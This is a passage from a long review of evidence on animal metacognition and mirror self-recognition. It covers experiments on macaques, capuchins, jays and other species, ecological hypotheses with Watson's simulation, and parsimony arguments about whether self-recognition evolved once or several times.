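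The evidence is strongest for rhesus macaques, mainly because researchers have tested them in so many ways. They can monitor their memory for the order of events, as well as whether a memory is present. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*) showed monkeys five pictures in turn and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys were less accurate when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they avoided those tests more often. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*) found that six macaques could judge their memory accurately both during the delay before a test and once the test had appeared.

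Great apes have had less training and fewer trials, and they vary more between individuals. They can also question a choice they have already made. O'Madagain's team let chimpanzees choose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows, then turned the boxes so that lenses made the other reward look larger. The chimpanzees peeked in from the top before choosing again, as did five-year-old children but not three-year-olds. Unlike the children, the chimpanzees ignored a partner who pointed to the other box.

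Capuchins' failures on these tests are the most informative. The monkeys looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent tubes, where looking could not reveal it. When looking became harder, they did less of it, whether or not it was useful. In another experiment, Beran's team had capuchins classify panels of dots by density. The monkeys learned to use a button for intermediate density but rarely used one for "uncertain," even when mistakes were penalized.

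The contrast between macaques and capuchins weakens the learned-cue explanation. Capuchins could learn a middle category, so if macaques treated "uncertain" as just another category, capuchins should have been able to do the same. But capuchins may have avoided "uncertain" because it earned no reward, whereas a correct "intermediate" answer did, and because they are unusually willing to take risks. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, capuchins declined somewhat more of the trials they were likely to fail. They also passed a version of Beran's walking test, though they were less precise than chimpanzees. Capuchins may have a weaker ability to monitor uncertainty, or they may seldom find it worth using.

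Foote and Crystal had rats judge whether a noise was short or long. As a useful control, the rats had to choose whether to decline the test before the response options appeared, and they declined more often when the noise's duration was near the middle of the range. Because the experimenters never changed that range, the rats could have learned which durations to avoid, as in the example with lines. Templer, Lee and Preston (2017) later reported that rats transferred their metacognitive responses between memory tests with different odors, which counts against that explanation.

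The results from dogs depend heavily on the setup. Ten dogs rarely checked a window in a box before choosing, whether or not they had seen the food go in. In a later study, dogs looked through a gap in a fence more often when they hadn't seen where the food was. Eaton and colleagues tested an arctic fox, which looked no more often when it hadn't seen the food being hidden, but this was a single former pet aged about 13, so the result is weak evidence about the species.

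Before a 2025 experiment on jays, birds had mostly failed to judge in advance what they knew. For *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) started with nine birds, but two lost interest. The experimenter put each remaining bird's favorite food under one of two red cups and its second-favorite under a blue cup at the side. She then moved the red cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. The bird could lift only one cup per trial. Each bird had 88 trials, half of them easy.

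| Jay | Took the sure food, easy trials | Took the sure food, hard trials | Accuracy when it tried a hard trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Dolci, Jaylo and Poe took the guaranteed food on significantly more than half of the hard trials, and were the only birds to score above chance on the hard trials they attempted. Loconsole and colleagues argue that these three must have been judging their own knowledge, because birds reacting only to the number of moves would have scored at chance when they tried.

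That does not follow, because some jays may just be better at tracking cups. If Dolci would get 83 percent of all hard trials right, she could decline most trials in which she saw several moves, choosing at random, and still get 83 percent of the rest right. Forced trials would have settled the question, but the experiment had none. Dolci also attempted only about a dozen hard trials. The birds chose with the red cups in front of them, so the result does not show that jays can judge their memory before a test, although the researchers suggest it does. The western scrub jay, a related bird, has done well on a different kind of test, looking into tubes more often when it had reason to be unsure where the food was.

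Clint Perry and Andrew Barron reported in 2013 that free-flying honeybees left a visual test without choosing more often when it was hard, that leaving raised their success rate, and that they did the same in a new task. Perry and Barron left open whether learned associations could explain the behavior. The transfer to a new task makes the simplest associative rule less likely, but nobody has shown that bees can decline a test before seeing it, as Hampton's macaques did.

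### Good memory monitors that fail the mark test

Rhesus macaques can tell when they have forgotten a picture, but without special training they ordinarily fail the mark test of mirror self-recognition. According to *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, some researchers take monkeys' failures with mirrors as evidence of a cognitive divide between apes and other species. On metacognition tests, however, macaques perform much like apes, and the clearest gap is between macaques and capuchins. Gorillas do about as well as other apes on the tubes task, a metacognition test, but give inconsistent results with mirrors.

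Training explains some of the difference. Macaques in opt-out tests usually get long training on computers, while animals in a standard mark test get a mirror and no training. After weeks of training with a mirror, macaques passed the mark test too. But training doesn't explain all of it, because free-ranging rhesus macaques looked for missing information in an experiment with only one trial per monkey.

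The mark test also requires an animal to connect an image outside its body with the body itself, while declining a test it would fail requires a signal about the state of its memory, which need not involve its appearance. An animal could therefore evolve or learn one of these abilities without the other. Self-modeling may be several traits with separate histories. In that case, a macaque's ability to monitor its memory is not evidence that its ancestors were evolving toward self-recognition, and a wrasse that recognizes its own face may be unable to tell what it has forgotten.

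## Which ecological pressures favor self-models

If self-modeling is several traits, different ways of life may favor different ones. An animal in a complicated society might need to represent itself among others, a heavy animal in the treetops might need to represent its own weight, and an animal with unreliable food might need to judge its own chances of finding some. Many researchers also think a large brain is a precondition. If unrelated species with self-models share a way of life that their close relatives lack, that would be good evidence that selection produced the trait more than once.

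### Complex social life

The social intelligence hypothesis holds that group life selects for larger brains and better cognition, because animals have to keep track of allies, rivals and partners. Group life could also favor a self-model. An animal deciding whether to challenge a rival has to compare itself with the rival, and one that deceives a companion does better if it can anticipate the effects of its own actions. In a passage from their elephant study quoted by Salon (2023), Plotnik and colleagues say that apes, dolphins and elephants respond similarly to mirrors because of convergent evolution, probably driven by complex social life and cooperation.

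The hypothesis predicts that social species will recognize themselves more often than solitary ones. Lei sorted more than 30 species by hand and found that those that consistently passed were all social, or at least semi-social in the orangutan's case. The three completely solitary species, giant pandas, sun bears and octopuses, all failed.

Three species are too few to show much. If one in five species could pass, social or not, all three would fail about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Octopuses also rely heavily on touch and chemical senses. Lei counts a species as social if its members tend to associate in groups of two or more, a definition that includes most of the species that fail.

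Orangutans are a hard case for the social explanation because adult males live mostly alone. Lei replies that young orangutans stay with their mothers for up to seven years and often play with others, so males could acquire self-recognition early and keep it. Two young chimpanzees kept the ability through a year without mirrors. Early acquisition explains how a solitary adult could have the ability, but not why selection favored it in orangutans and not in monkeys, many of which have more demanding social lives. Social life might be necessary but not sufficient, in which case some other pressure has to explain the difference between orangutans and monkeys.

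The crow family doesn't fit the social explanation well either. Clark's nutcrackers are much less social than some of their relatives, yet they responded to marks in one study, especially when the mirror was blurry. None of the azure-winged magpies that Vanhooland and colleagues tested passed, although that species breeds cooperatively.

The cleaner wrasse fits better. Females live in a male's harem, ranked by size, and the largest can change sex and take over. Cleaners also prefer eating a client fish's protective mucus to eating its parasites, but a cheated client may chase them or go elsewhere, and other clients watch how cleaners behave. A cleaner that has been chased treats that client better when they meet again minutes later. Kohda and colleagues suggest that treating clients as agents may strengthen the fish's perception of its own agency.

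Many fish live in harems and change sex, but complex cleaning relationships occur only in the cleaner wrasse's genus, *Labroides*. Researchers could compare *Labroides* with related fish that live in harems but do not clean. If only the cleaners passed the mirror mark test, dealing with clients would explain the result better than group life would. But cleaners also look for small spots all day, so experimenters would need a mark that both kinds of fish want to remove.

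### Brain size

A larger brain might have room for representations that don't fit in a smaller one. Researchers measure brain size either absolutely or relative to what they would expect for the animal's body size. Great apes, elephants and dolphins fit this hypothesis reasonably well on both measures. But gorillas have larger brains than chimpanzees and less consistent results on mirror tests, and ravens and parrots fail these tests despite having large brains for birds.

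The wrasse is a much bigger exception. Sogawa and colleagues argue that its success calls into question how large a brain self-recognition requires, even relative to body size, although a large brain could still make the ability more likely. Brain size is also an incomplete explanation because neural tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection will favor using it for a self-model only if the self-model improves fitness.

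Kohda and colleagues consider combining the two hypotheses: brain complexity might explain the solitary orangutan, and a complex social life might explain the wrasse. But macaques have much larger brains than wrasse and also live in complex societies, so if either factor were enough, they should pass the mark test without training.

Kohda and colleagues can answer that many failures are false negatives, as a wrasse's failure with a blue mark would have been, but this answer weakens every ecological hypothesis. If most vertebrates can recognize themselves and fail only because of how researchers test them, there is no difference in this ability between species for social life or brain size to explain. Kohda and colleagues accept this and favor the view that the ability is very old.

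### Heavy apes on thin branches

Povinelli thought that social life could not explain why solitary orangutans pass the mirror test and sociable monkeys fail it. In 1989 and 1991 he did fieldwork in Sumatra with the anthropologist John Cant, who was studying how apes and monkeys move through the trees. In *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception* (1995), they proposed that the ancestor of the great apes evolved a limited concept of self because it was too heavy to travel through the trees automatically.

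The mechanical problem is easy to state. *Factors Affecting the Compliance and Sway Properties of Tree Branches* explains that branches bend most at the edge of a tree's crown, which is where an animal crosses to the next tree. For a simple round branch of constant thickness, fixed at the trunk, the end sinks by approximately

δ = 4mgL³ / (3πEr⁴)

where m is the animal's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the branch's length, r is its radius and E is the stiffness of the wood. An 80-kilogram ape bends the branch ten times as far as an 8-kilogram monkey would, and a branch half as thick bends 16 times as far. The monkey can jump onto the end and hold on. The ape has to take its own weight into account before it moves, because a fall from that height can kill it.

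Orangutans seem to do this. According to *Discover*, they pause, change their minds, spread their weight over several supports, and rock a tree until it sways close enough to its neighbor. Cant calls this slow, deliberate travel "clambering." *Terrestrial Positional Behavior of Wild Pongo pygmaeus* describes orangutans as the only great apes that live mainly in trees, with a wider range of postures and movements than African apes.

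An ape that estimates its own weight, revises the estimate as it grows and uses it to choose branches has a self-model of its body. Povinelli and Cant argue that millions of years of falls also led apes to evolve the ability to work out what had gone wrong, and so to think of themselves as causes. They borrow from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought infants become aware of their actions and intentions when those actions fail. An ape that thinks of itself as a cause could notice that it causes everything its reflection does. But choosing a branch requires only an estimate of weight, which an animal could have without any general concept of itself as a cause.

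The orangutan, otherwise an exception, is the best example for this hypothesis. Chimpanzees and gorillas spend more time on the ground, but they could have inherited the ability from a heavy, tree-dwelling ancestor, and gorillas may have partly lost it since. De Waal objected that some spider monkeys' climbing is as complex and premeditated as that of orangutans. But spider monkeys are far lighter, so misjudging a branch is less dangerous for them.

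At most, clambering can explain self-recognition in apes. Povinelli answered skeptics by saying that only great apes and humans recognize themselves, and that nobody else had explained why. That was a good reply in the 1990s, but there is now fairly strong evidence that dolphins, which don't climb, also recognize themselves. A broader version that might cover more species is that selection may favor a model of one's own body wherever its size or weight often decides whether an action succeeds. Wrasse could fit this version, since larger fish usually win their fights.

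Tests of body knowledge would test the hypothesis more directly than mirror tests do. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* describes one in which infants try to push a shopping cart while standing on a blanket attached to it, and must realize that their own body is in the way. To test body knowledge in clambering, an experimenter could train apes and monkeys to wear a weighted vest and see which of them immediately avoid supports that would hold them only without the vest. Povinelli and Cant's hypothesis predicts that orangutans will adjust before they fall, and that monkeys will do so less reliably.

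### Unpredictable food

Hypotheses about food mostly concern metacognition. An animal can rely on habit if its food is always in the same place, but when the food moves or runs out, it helps the animal to know whether its memory is good enough to act on or it should look again. Subias and colleagues describe a proposal that metacognition is more likely to evolve in species with fluctuating food supplies and social structures. They also discuss the psychologist Michael Tomasello's suggestion that early great apes competed intensely for food, and that this competition favored both metacognition and the ability to predict rivals' behavior.

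Subias and colleagues raise the possibility that socially tolerant species are better at inhibiting their impulses, an ability linked to metacognition. If so, Tonkean macaques should do better at metacognition than the more despotic rhesus macaques. Tomasello's account suggests the opposite, that species with fiercer competition should do better.

Comparing close relatives that live differently is a good way to test such ideas, because they share most of their biology. *Using Natural Ecology to Predict Higher Cognition in Human and Non-human Primates* (Schwartz, 2019) gives an example from research on spatial memory. Wied's marmosets feed heavily on tree gum, which stays in one place, while golden lion tamarins range more widely for fruit and insects. When Michael Platt's team tested their memory for locations, the marmosets did better after five minutes, but after a day or two only the tamarins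 still did better than chance.

Schwartz suggests a similar test for metacognition. Female chimpanzees and male capuchins usually leave the group they were born in and have to learn many new faces, while the opposite sex stays. If this pressure shaped metacognition, the sex that leaves should be better at judging how well it remembers faces, but not how well it remembers, say, edible fruits. The test would compare animals of the same species, so species differences in brain size or test-taking style couldn't explain the result.

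Capuchins are a hard case for the food hypothesis. They eat fruit, insects and small vertebrates, and much of their food is hidden or hard to open, so they should benefit from judging their chances of getting it. Yet they rarely decline difficult trials, and they tolerate risk unusually well. Perhaps uncertain food sometimes favors taking risks over judging the odds. If so, the hypothesis has to specify when uncertain food favors each.

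### Watson's simulation

Watson built a simulation of evolution that specifies exactly this. Each simulated animal makes 100 choices in its life between a sure payoff of 1 and a task that pays R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It inherits two traits. Bias, B, runs from −1 to 1 and inclines it to decline or attempt the task regardless of its chances. Metacognition, M, runs from 0 to 1 and makes its estimate of those chances more accurate. Each choice has five steps:

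1. The program draws the true chance of success, P, from a beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ and its precision is φ, so P ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ). A higher φ keeps P closer to μ.
2. The animal estimates P with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 − M.
3. It adds its bias B to the estimate, and the program cuts off the result at 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the result by R, attempts the task if the product is above 1, and declines if it is below 1.
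5. If it attempts the task, it succeeds with probability P.

An animal's fitness is its total payoff minus cM, where c is the amount subtracted for perfect metacognition. Animals reproduce asexually in proportion to fitness, and their offspring inherit B and M with small random changes. Watson tried three values of μ (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), five of φ (from 1 to 20), four of R (from 1.5 to 4) and four of c (from 5 to 20), and ran each of the 240 combinations 36 times.

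When μ = 0.5 and R = 2, an animal that always attempts the task earns an average of 2 × 0.5 = 1 per choice. An animal that always declines also earns 1 per choice, so each earns 100 over a lifetime. An animal with perfect monitoring attempts the task only when P is above 0.5. With φ = 2, every value of P is equally likely, so it attempts half of the tasks. Its average chance of success on those is 0.75, so it earns an average of 1.5 per attempt and 1 each time it declines. Its lifetime total is 125, a gain of 25, which is more than the highest cost of 20.

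With φ = 20, P stays close to 0.5. When it is above 0.5 it averages only about 0.59, so the animal earns about 1.18 on the tasks it attempts. The gain is about 9, less than a cost of 10. The same calculation for all five values of φ gives:

| φ | Standard deviation of P | Gain from perfect monitoring | Costs the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 31.8 | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 25.0 | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
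| 5 | 0.20 | 17.0 | 5, 10, 15 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 12.3 | 5, 10 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 8.8 | 5 |

The comparison with a fixed choice slightly overstates the case for metacognition, because an animal's estimate is weakly related to the true chance even when M is 0. With φ = 2, an unbiased animal gains about 6.5 from this relation at no cost. Perfect monitoring adds only about 18.5 more, which is just under the highest cost.

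In the simulation, metacognition evolved either when the environment was uncertain (μ = 0.5 and φ close to 1) or when the task was difficult and the reward was large (μ = 0.25 and R above 2). It evolved most strongly in the second case, and with R at 4 it evolved at almost every cost and level of variability.

If μ = 0.25 and R = 4, both fixed choices again yield 100, but each success is worth twice as much as in the first example. Perfect monitoring gains about 41 with φ = 2 and still gains about 15 with φ = 20. Watson's example is an omnivore that can eat plants or hunt valuable but elusive prey, and so benefits from noticing when the prey is unusually easy to catch. When chances of success vary little and one option is clearly better on average, bias is enough, so the animals evolve to attempt nearly everything or nearly nothing and do not evolve metacognition.

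Capuchins' taste for risk and uneven monitoring could have evolved where tasks were easy and rewards high. Under those conditions in Watson's model, moderate metacognition evolved together with a bias toward attempting the task. For example, if μ = 0.75 and R = 4, always attempting the task earns 300, and with φ = 2 perfect monitoring adds only about 2. When Watson held M at several fixed levels in a similar case, average fitness barely differed, so selection on metacognition was weak. But Watson proposed this explanation already knowing how capuchins behave, and offers no measurements of how often wild capuchins succeed at getting food. Such measurements could show that the explanation is wrong.

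The model has no social interaction, so it can't be used to compare the food hypothesis with the social one. Watson notes that some largely solitary cephalopods use deception and sexual mimicry, which might indicate metacognition without much social life. But an animal can deceive others without monitoring what it knows. The simulated animals also can't learn during their lives, whereas real animals might learn which tasks usually fail and get much of the benefit of metacognition without having it.

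Watson also assumes that the opt-out test measures metacognition. In the model, P is the chance of success, whether that chance depends on the animal's memory or on the task. Watson acknowledges that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward. The simulation therefore shows when selection favors better information about a gamble. That information comes from a self-model only if the animal's own knowledge or ability is what varies from one choice to the next.

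### Testing the hypotheses across species

Watson reports that nobody has done a formal phylogenetic analysis of metacognition, partly because many groups of animals remain untested. Nobody appears to have done one for mirror self-recognition either. Lei used no statistical test in the review and recommends a meta-analysis that would measure sociality on a numerical scale.

A phylogenetic analysis is necessary because an ordinary correlation would count chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as three separate cases in favor of the brain-size hypothesis, even if they inherited both large brains and self-recognition from one ancestor. A phylogenetic regression gives close relatives less weight because they are likely to resemble each other through shared ancestry.

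MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted performance. They also found a link with diet. In National Geographic's *This is how you study the evolution of animal intelligence*, the psychologist Robin Dunbar objects that this link was no surprise, because both tests were really foraging tasks. The same problem would affect research on self-models. Opt-out tests with food rewards may favor the food hypothesis, and mirror tests may favor the social one, because an animal first has to stop treating its reflection as a stranger.

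Uneven sampling would also bias the result. Priestley and colleagues reviewed 89 studies of mirror self-recognition and related tests, covering 62 species from 17 orders, and found that large-brained species were overrepresented. Suppose two species are equally able to recognize themselves and each study has a 30 percent chance of detecting this. A species tested five times has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one positive result, compared with 30 percent for a species tested once. If researchers repeat tests mainly on large-brained species, brain size will seem to predict self-recognition even if it has no effect.

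The mirror test is biased toward species that rely on sight and can reach the mark, as *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* also notes. Primates tend to have good eyesight, hands, large brains and complex societies, so an analysis that left out eyesight and hands could wrongly attribute passing the test to large brains or complex societies. A sound analysis would need to include the number of studies, the number of animals tested, and whether each species can see and reach the mark.

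There may be too little variation in metacognition to analyze. Most primate studies have used rhesus macaques, and Watson finds few consistent reports of species that fail. Even with better data, this approach would depend on correlations between ecology and behavior, and an ability's current use may differ from the one it evolved for, as Schwartz, Pournaghdali and Hess caution in *Comparative Approaches to the Natural Ecology of Metacognition*. An animal that now uses metacognition to find food may have inherited it from an ancestor that used it for something else.

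## Whether self-recognition evolved once or several times

How animals live explains only some of the mirror results. Another approach is to place the results on an evolutionary tree and work out where self-recognition must have appeared or disappeared. Researchers have proposed four histories, ranging from a single recent origin in apes to a single ancient origin in fish.

### The four hypotheses

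Gallup thinks self-recognition appeared once, in an ancestor of the great apes, which Sogawa and colleagues call the "Big Bang" hypothesis. If it is correct, other animals' reported passes of the mirror test will turn out to be mistakes. Orangutans split off before gorillas, chimpanzees and humans separated, so if orangutans and chimpanzees inherited self-recognition from a common ancestor, gorillas must either have it or have lost it.

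De Waal argues that self-awareness may instead develop in layers, like an onion. Every animal needs some concept of itself, and species differ in how much they add to it. He cites brown capuchins that were shown either a mirror or an unfamiliar monkey. From the first time they saw the mirror, females made eye contact with their reflection about 38 times as often as with a stranger, and males about 11 times as often. They treated the reflection differently from a stranger even though they did not recognize themselves. *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* points out that a pass-or-fail test makes any difference look like a sharp boundary, so such cases are easy to miss. The gradualist view predicts many intermediate species, some of which will pass after training or with a mark they can feel.

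A third group of researchers proposes that self-recognition evolved several times independently. Reiss and Marino (2001), in *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin*, described their two dolphins as a case of evolutionary convergence with apes. Separate origins are plausible because dolphin and primate brains are organized very differently. Wong, in *Dolphin Self-Recognition Mirrors Our Own*, also reports that dolphins don't tend to groom each other, so their interest in marks can't simply be a by-product of primate grooming. Marino (2002), in *Convergence of complex cognitive abilities in cetaceans and primates*, extended the argument to social behavior and the understanding of artificial languages. Prior and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their magpies. If this hypothesis is right, many close relatives of the species that pass the mirror test will fail it, and the species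 that pass may use different brain mechanisms.

In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues propose that all these animals inherited self-awareness from a common ancestor. This ancestor was a fish that lived before ray-finned fish, such as the wrasse, split from lobe-finned fish, the group that gave rise to all land vertebrates. If they are right, most vertebrates should pass once researchers find a suitable test. Sharks and rays split off even earlier, so a convincing pass by one of them would push the origin further back.

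### Counting gains and losses

Biologists often compare such histories by parsimony, preferring the one that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. The following tree has eight kinds of animals, with published passes accepted at face value. The fighting fish counts as a failure because, as de Waal suggests, it may see its reflection as another fish.

```
Bony vertebrates
├── Ray-finned fish
│   ├── Cleaner wrasse: pass
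│   └── Siamese fighting fish: fail
└── Land vertebrates
    ├── Birds
    │   ├── Magpie: pass
    │   └── Raven: fail
    └── Placental mammals
        ├── Elephant: pass
        └── Dolphins and primates
            ├── Dolphin: pass
            └── Primates
                ├── Great apes: pass
                └── Monkeys: fail
```

If self-recognition arose separately in each successful lineage, it evolved five times and was never lost. A single origin before the first split in the tree would require four changes instead of five, because the ability would have arisen once and then disappeared in monkeys, ravens and fighting fish. Other histories also require only four. For example, the ability could have arisen in the ancestor of placental mammals, disappeared in monkeys, and arisen again in magpies and in wrasse.

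Under Gallup's hypothesis, self-recognition evolved only once, but this requires rejecting the mirror-test passes of elephants, dolphins, magpies and wrasse. The gradualist view ranks species by their level of self-recognition instead of dividing them into those that pass and those that fail. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting fish are at level 1, monkeys, ravens and wrasse at level 2, and great apes, elephants, dolphins and magpies at level 3. If the common ancestor was at level 2, the four level 3 groups could each have risen one level while fighting fish fell one, for a total of five changes. Or the ancestor of land vertebrates could have risen to level 3, with monkeys, ravens and fighting fish each later falling one level, for a total of four. Gradualism makes each change smaller but leaves open whether the highest level evolved once or several times.

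The magpie result failed to replicate, and all the wrasse results come from one laboratory, so a second count without them is useful. Each cell gives gains plus losses of self-recognition.

| Results used | Separate origin in each lineage | One origin in an early vertebrate | Fewest changes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |
| Magpie's pass removed | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 |
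| Wrasse's pass removed | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 |
| Both passes removed | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 |
| All failures treated as unknown | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |

Without the magpie, the simplest history has one origin in early placental mammals, another in wrasse, and a loss in monkeys. Without the wrasse, there is no reason to place the origin before the split between fish and land vertebrates. Without either, the simplest history has only the mammalian origin and the loss in monkeys. None of the four hypotheses proposes this last history, which suggests that researchers have paid more attention to the extremes than to intermediate histories.

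The counts also depend on which animals are in the tree. Giant pandas, which are more closely related to dolphins than to primates, have failed the mark test, and so have keas, which are parrots. Adding both leaves the separate-origins history at five gains but raises the early-vertebrate history to six changes (one gain and five losses), so the separate-origins history now requires fewer changes. Researchers have reported many more failures than passes, so a fuller tree would probably favor separate origins more strongly if the failures were genuine.

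Counting gains and losses equally is also questionable, since a complex ability may be easier to lose than to evolve. If a loss counts as w gains, a single early origin has a score of 1 + 3w in the original tree and 1 + 5w in the larger one, compared with 5 for separate origins. A single origin is then more parsimonious in the larger tree whenever w is below 0.8. Nobody has measured w for self-recognition, so we can't use parsimony to choose between one origin and several.

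### How much depends on the failures

Treating failures as unknown changes the table's results the most. A single early origin then needs only one evolutionary change, compared with five for separate origins. But this method would favor shared ancestry for any trait found in distant relatives. A biologist who recorded that bats and birds fly, but treated every other animal as unknown, would conclude that the two inherited flight from a common ancestor. The case for shared ancestry therefore needs evidence that particular species that failed can in fact recognize themselves.

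Kohda and colleagues note that only about 30 to 40 percent of individuals pass the mirror test even in apes, elephants and magpies, and they think it irrational to conclude that the others lack self-awareness. This is reasonable for individuals, but it doesn't explain why a whole species fails. If 35 percent of ravens could pass, the chance that all ten in the main study would fail is about 1 percent (0.65¹⁰). A better explanation would be an obstacle that affects every raven, just as blue and green marks made every wrasse fail.

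They also propose that using a mirror as a tool is a sign of self-recognition. Gibbons, African grey parrots, pigs, sea lions, New Caledonian crows and several monkey species have failed to remove marks but can reportedly use mirrors to get information. If the proposal is right, these animals recognize their reflection but ignore the mark, and many of the failures on a fuller evolutionary tree, including the monkeys', would count as passes.

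This goes too far, because an animal can learn where a reflected object is without learning who the reflected animal is. Marmosets could find hidden food with a mirror yet tried to eat chocolate off their reflection. Kohda and colleagues concede that the marmosets probably didn't recognize themselves, and that using a mirror to find things may be separable from self-recognition. More tests with marks that matter to each species would be better evidence. Ravens would be a good species to test first, because a pass would remove one of the three losses in the original tree.

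### Inherited parts

Self-recognition could also have evolved several times from abilities that animals already had, much as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes using a gene they had both inherited. One is predicting the sensations that one's own movements will cause, which nearly all animals can do in some form. Another is recognizing individual faces. An animal with both abilities might only need to connect them, by noticing that one face moves whenever the animal does.

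Recognizing faces doesn't require a large brain. Kohda and colleagues cite evidence of face recognition in cichlids, discus fish, medaka, guppies, sticklebacks and paper wasps. People are worse at recognizing upside-down faces, a sign that they process the face as a whole, and two fish species show the same effect. A wrasse that already stores its neighbors' faces may therefore be able to store its own without a new kind of memory.

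It is less clear that vertebrates inherited this ability from one ancestor. Kohda and colleagues' evolutionary tree shows individual recognition in mammals, birds and ray-finned fish, but only a sense of familiarity in reptiles and sharks, and perhaps in amphibians. An animal with only a sense of familiarity can tell familiar individuals from strangers but not from one another. Face recognition may have evolved several times, or researchers may not have looked hard enough in reptiles, amphibians and sharks, a risk of false negatives that also affects tests of self-recognition.

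Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that similar behavior in distant species need not come from similar mental processes, because brains evolve together with particular senses and bodies. They say that a claim of convergence must specify the ancestral state and what the lineages converged on. In self-recognition, a chimpanzee may respond to a mark with its hand and a dolphin by turning its body, but this shows only that their behavior converged. The mechanisms could differ, or they could share old parts that each lineage combined in its own way.

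This middle case makes repeated origins more plausible, since each origin would be a small step. It also fits the results from trained macaques. If training can supply the missing connection, evolution may only have to make that connection easier to learn. The number of origins would then differ by ability. Movement prediction could have evolved once, long ago, face recognition a few times, and the habit of using a reflection to inspect oneself many times.

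Researchers could test whether self-recognition evolved once or several times by comparing how animals recognize themselves. Wrasse that have learned to use a mirror can recognize themselves from a still image of their face. If dolphins relied on movement instead, that would be evidence that self-recognition evolved separately in the two lineages. If both relied on faces, they might have inherited either self-recognition or only face recognition from a common ancestor, so researchers would also need to compare the brain circuits involved.

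### Whether missing ecological explanations favor shared ancestry

Kohda and colleagues argue against separate origins, mainly because neither brain size nor any known ecological pressure explains which species pass the mirror test. If self-recognition had evolved repeatedly, they reason, the lineages that have it should share a trait or pressure that favored it. They also find it hard to see why a small-brained fish would have evolved more self-awareness than most mammals and birds.

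The absence of an explanation is evidence against repeated origins only if researchers would probably have found one by now. The tree has only five successful lineages, at least two of them doubtful, and nobody appears to have done a formal phylogenetic analysis. Suppose the chance of still having no good explanation is 70 percent if the ability evolved repeatedly and 95 percent if it evolved once. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of a single origin only to about 58 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)).

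The argument also fits badly with the claim that most failures are false negatives. Kohda and colleagues can't use the failures of large-brained and social species to reject ecological explanations while dismissing those same failures as false negatives.

Shared ancestry needs an ecological explanation too. Some pressure must have favored self-recognition in early fish and then preserved it for more than 400 million years, because traits that no longer help an animal tend to disappear, as eyes have in many cave fish. Kohda and colleagues suggest that even solitary animals have to deal with neighbors, mates, predators and prey. Pressures this widespread could explain why selection kept the ability in so many lineages, but they could equally well have produced it several times, so they don't help decide between the two histories.

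Cleaning other fish might explain how the small-brained wrasse came to recognize itself, by giving it both the abilities that self-recognition requires and an advantage in combining them. Testing its noncleaning relatives would also help to date self-recognition, since a pass would suggest an older origin.

### The history of metacognition

Metacognition may have a simpler history, at least among primates. Subias and colleagues rate the evidence for it as high in chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques, moderate in tufted capuchins, and low in lemurs. Lion-tailed and Japanese macaques and Guinea baboons also looked for information when they needed it. The simplest explanation is that apes and Old World monkeys inherited the ability from their common ancestor, which lived roughly 25 to 30 million years ago, since otherwise it would have had to evolve twice.

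The origin of metacognition may be older, depending on whether capuchins, lemurs and rats have it. If rats and capuchins do and lemurs don't, two histories each require two changes. Metacognition either arose separately in rats and in the ancestor of monkeys and apes, or arose once before rodents and primates split and was later lost in lemurs. If capuchins also lack it, a single origin requires three changes, while separate origins still require two. But Subias and colleagues consider firm conclusions premature. The lemurs' failure comes from one study, and they may not have understood the transparent tubes, or may have looked inside unnecessarily because it took so little effort.

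If more distantly related animals also have metacognition, it either evolved additional times or evolved much earlier. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* credits dolphins with both mirror self-recognition and metacognition, but its claim about metacognition relies on the ambiguous experiment in which one dolphin judged tones that were hard to tell apart. The evidence from jays and honeybees is ambiguous too. The case for convergence is therefore weaker for metacognition than for mirror self-recognition, even though more species have shown some sign of metacognition.

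Shared mistakes may be more informative about ancestry than shared successes. Any system that judges its memory well will be confident when it is right, however it evolved, but two systems that make the same odd errors may have inherited the same mechanism. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) compares the macaques' misplaced confidence in high-contrast pictures with people's mistaken expectation that they would remember words in large print better than words in small print. The macaques lost rewards because of their bias, so it is hard to explain as a strategy they learned from the experiment's rewards.

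The monkeys used other visual cues too. Even among trials they got right, they bet high more often when a picture was complex or unlike the rest of the set, and less often when the wrong answers resembled the right one. They did remember complex and distinctive pictures more easily. Contrast is probably also a useful guide outside the laboratory, since things that stand out are often more memorable.

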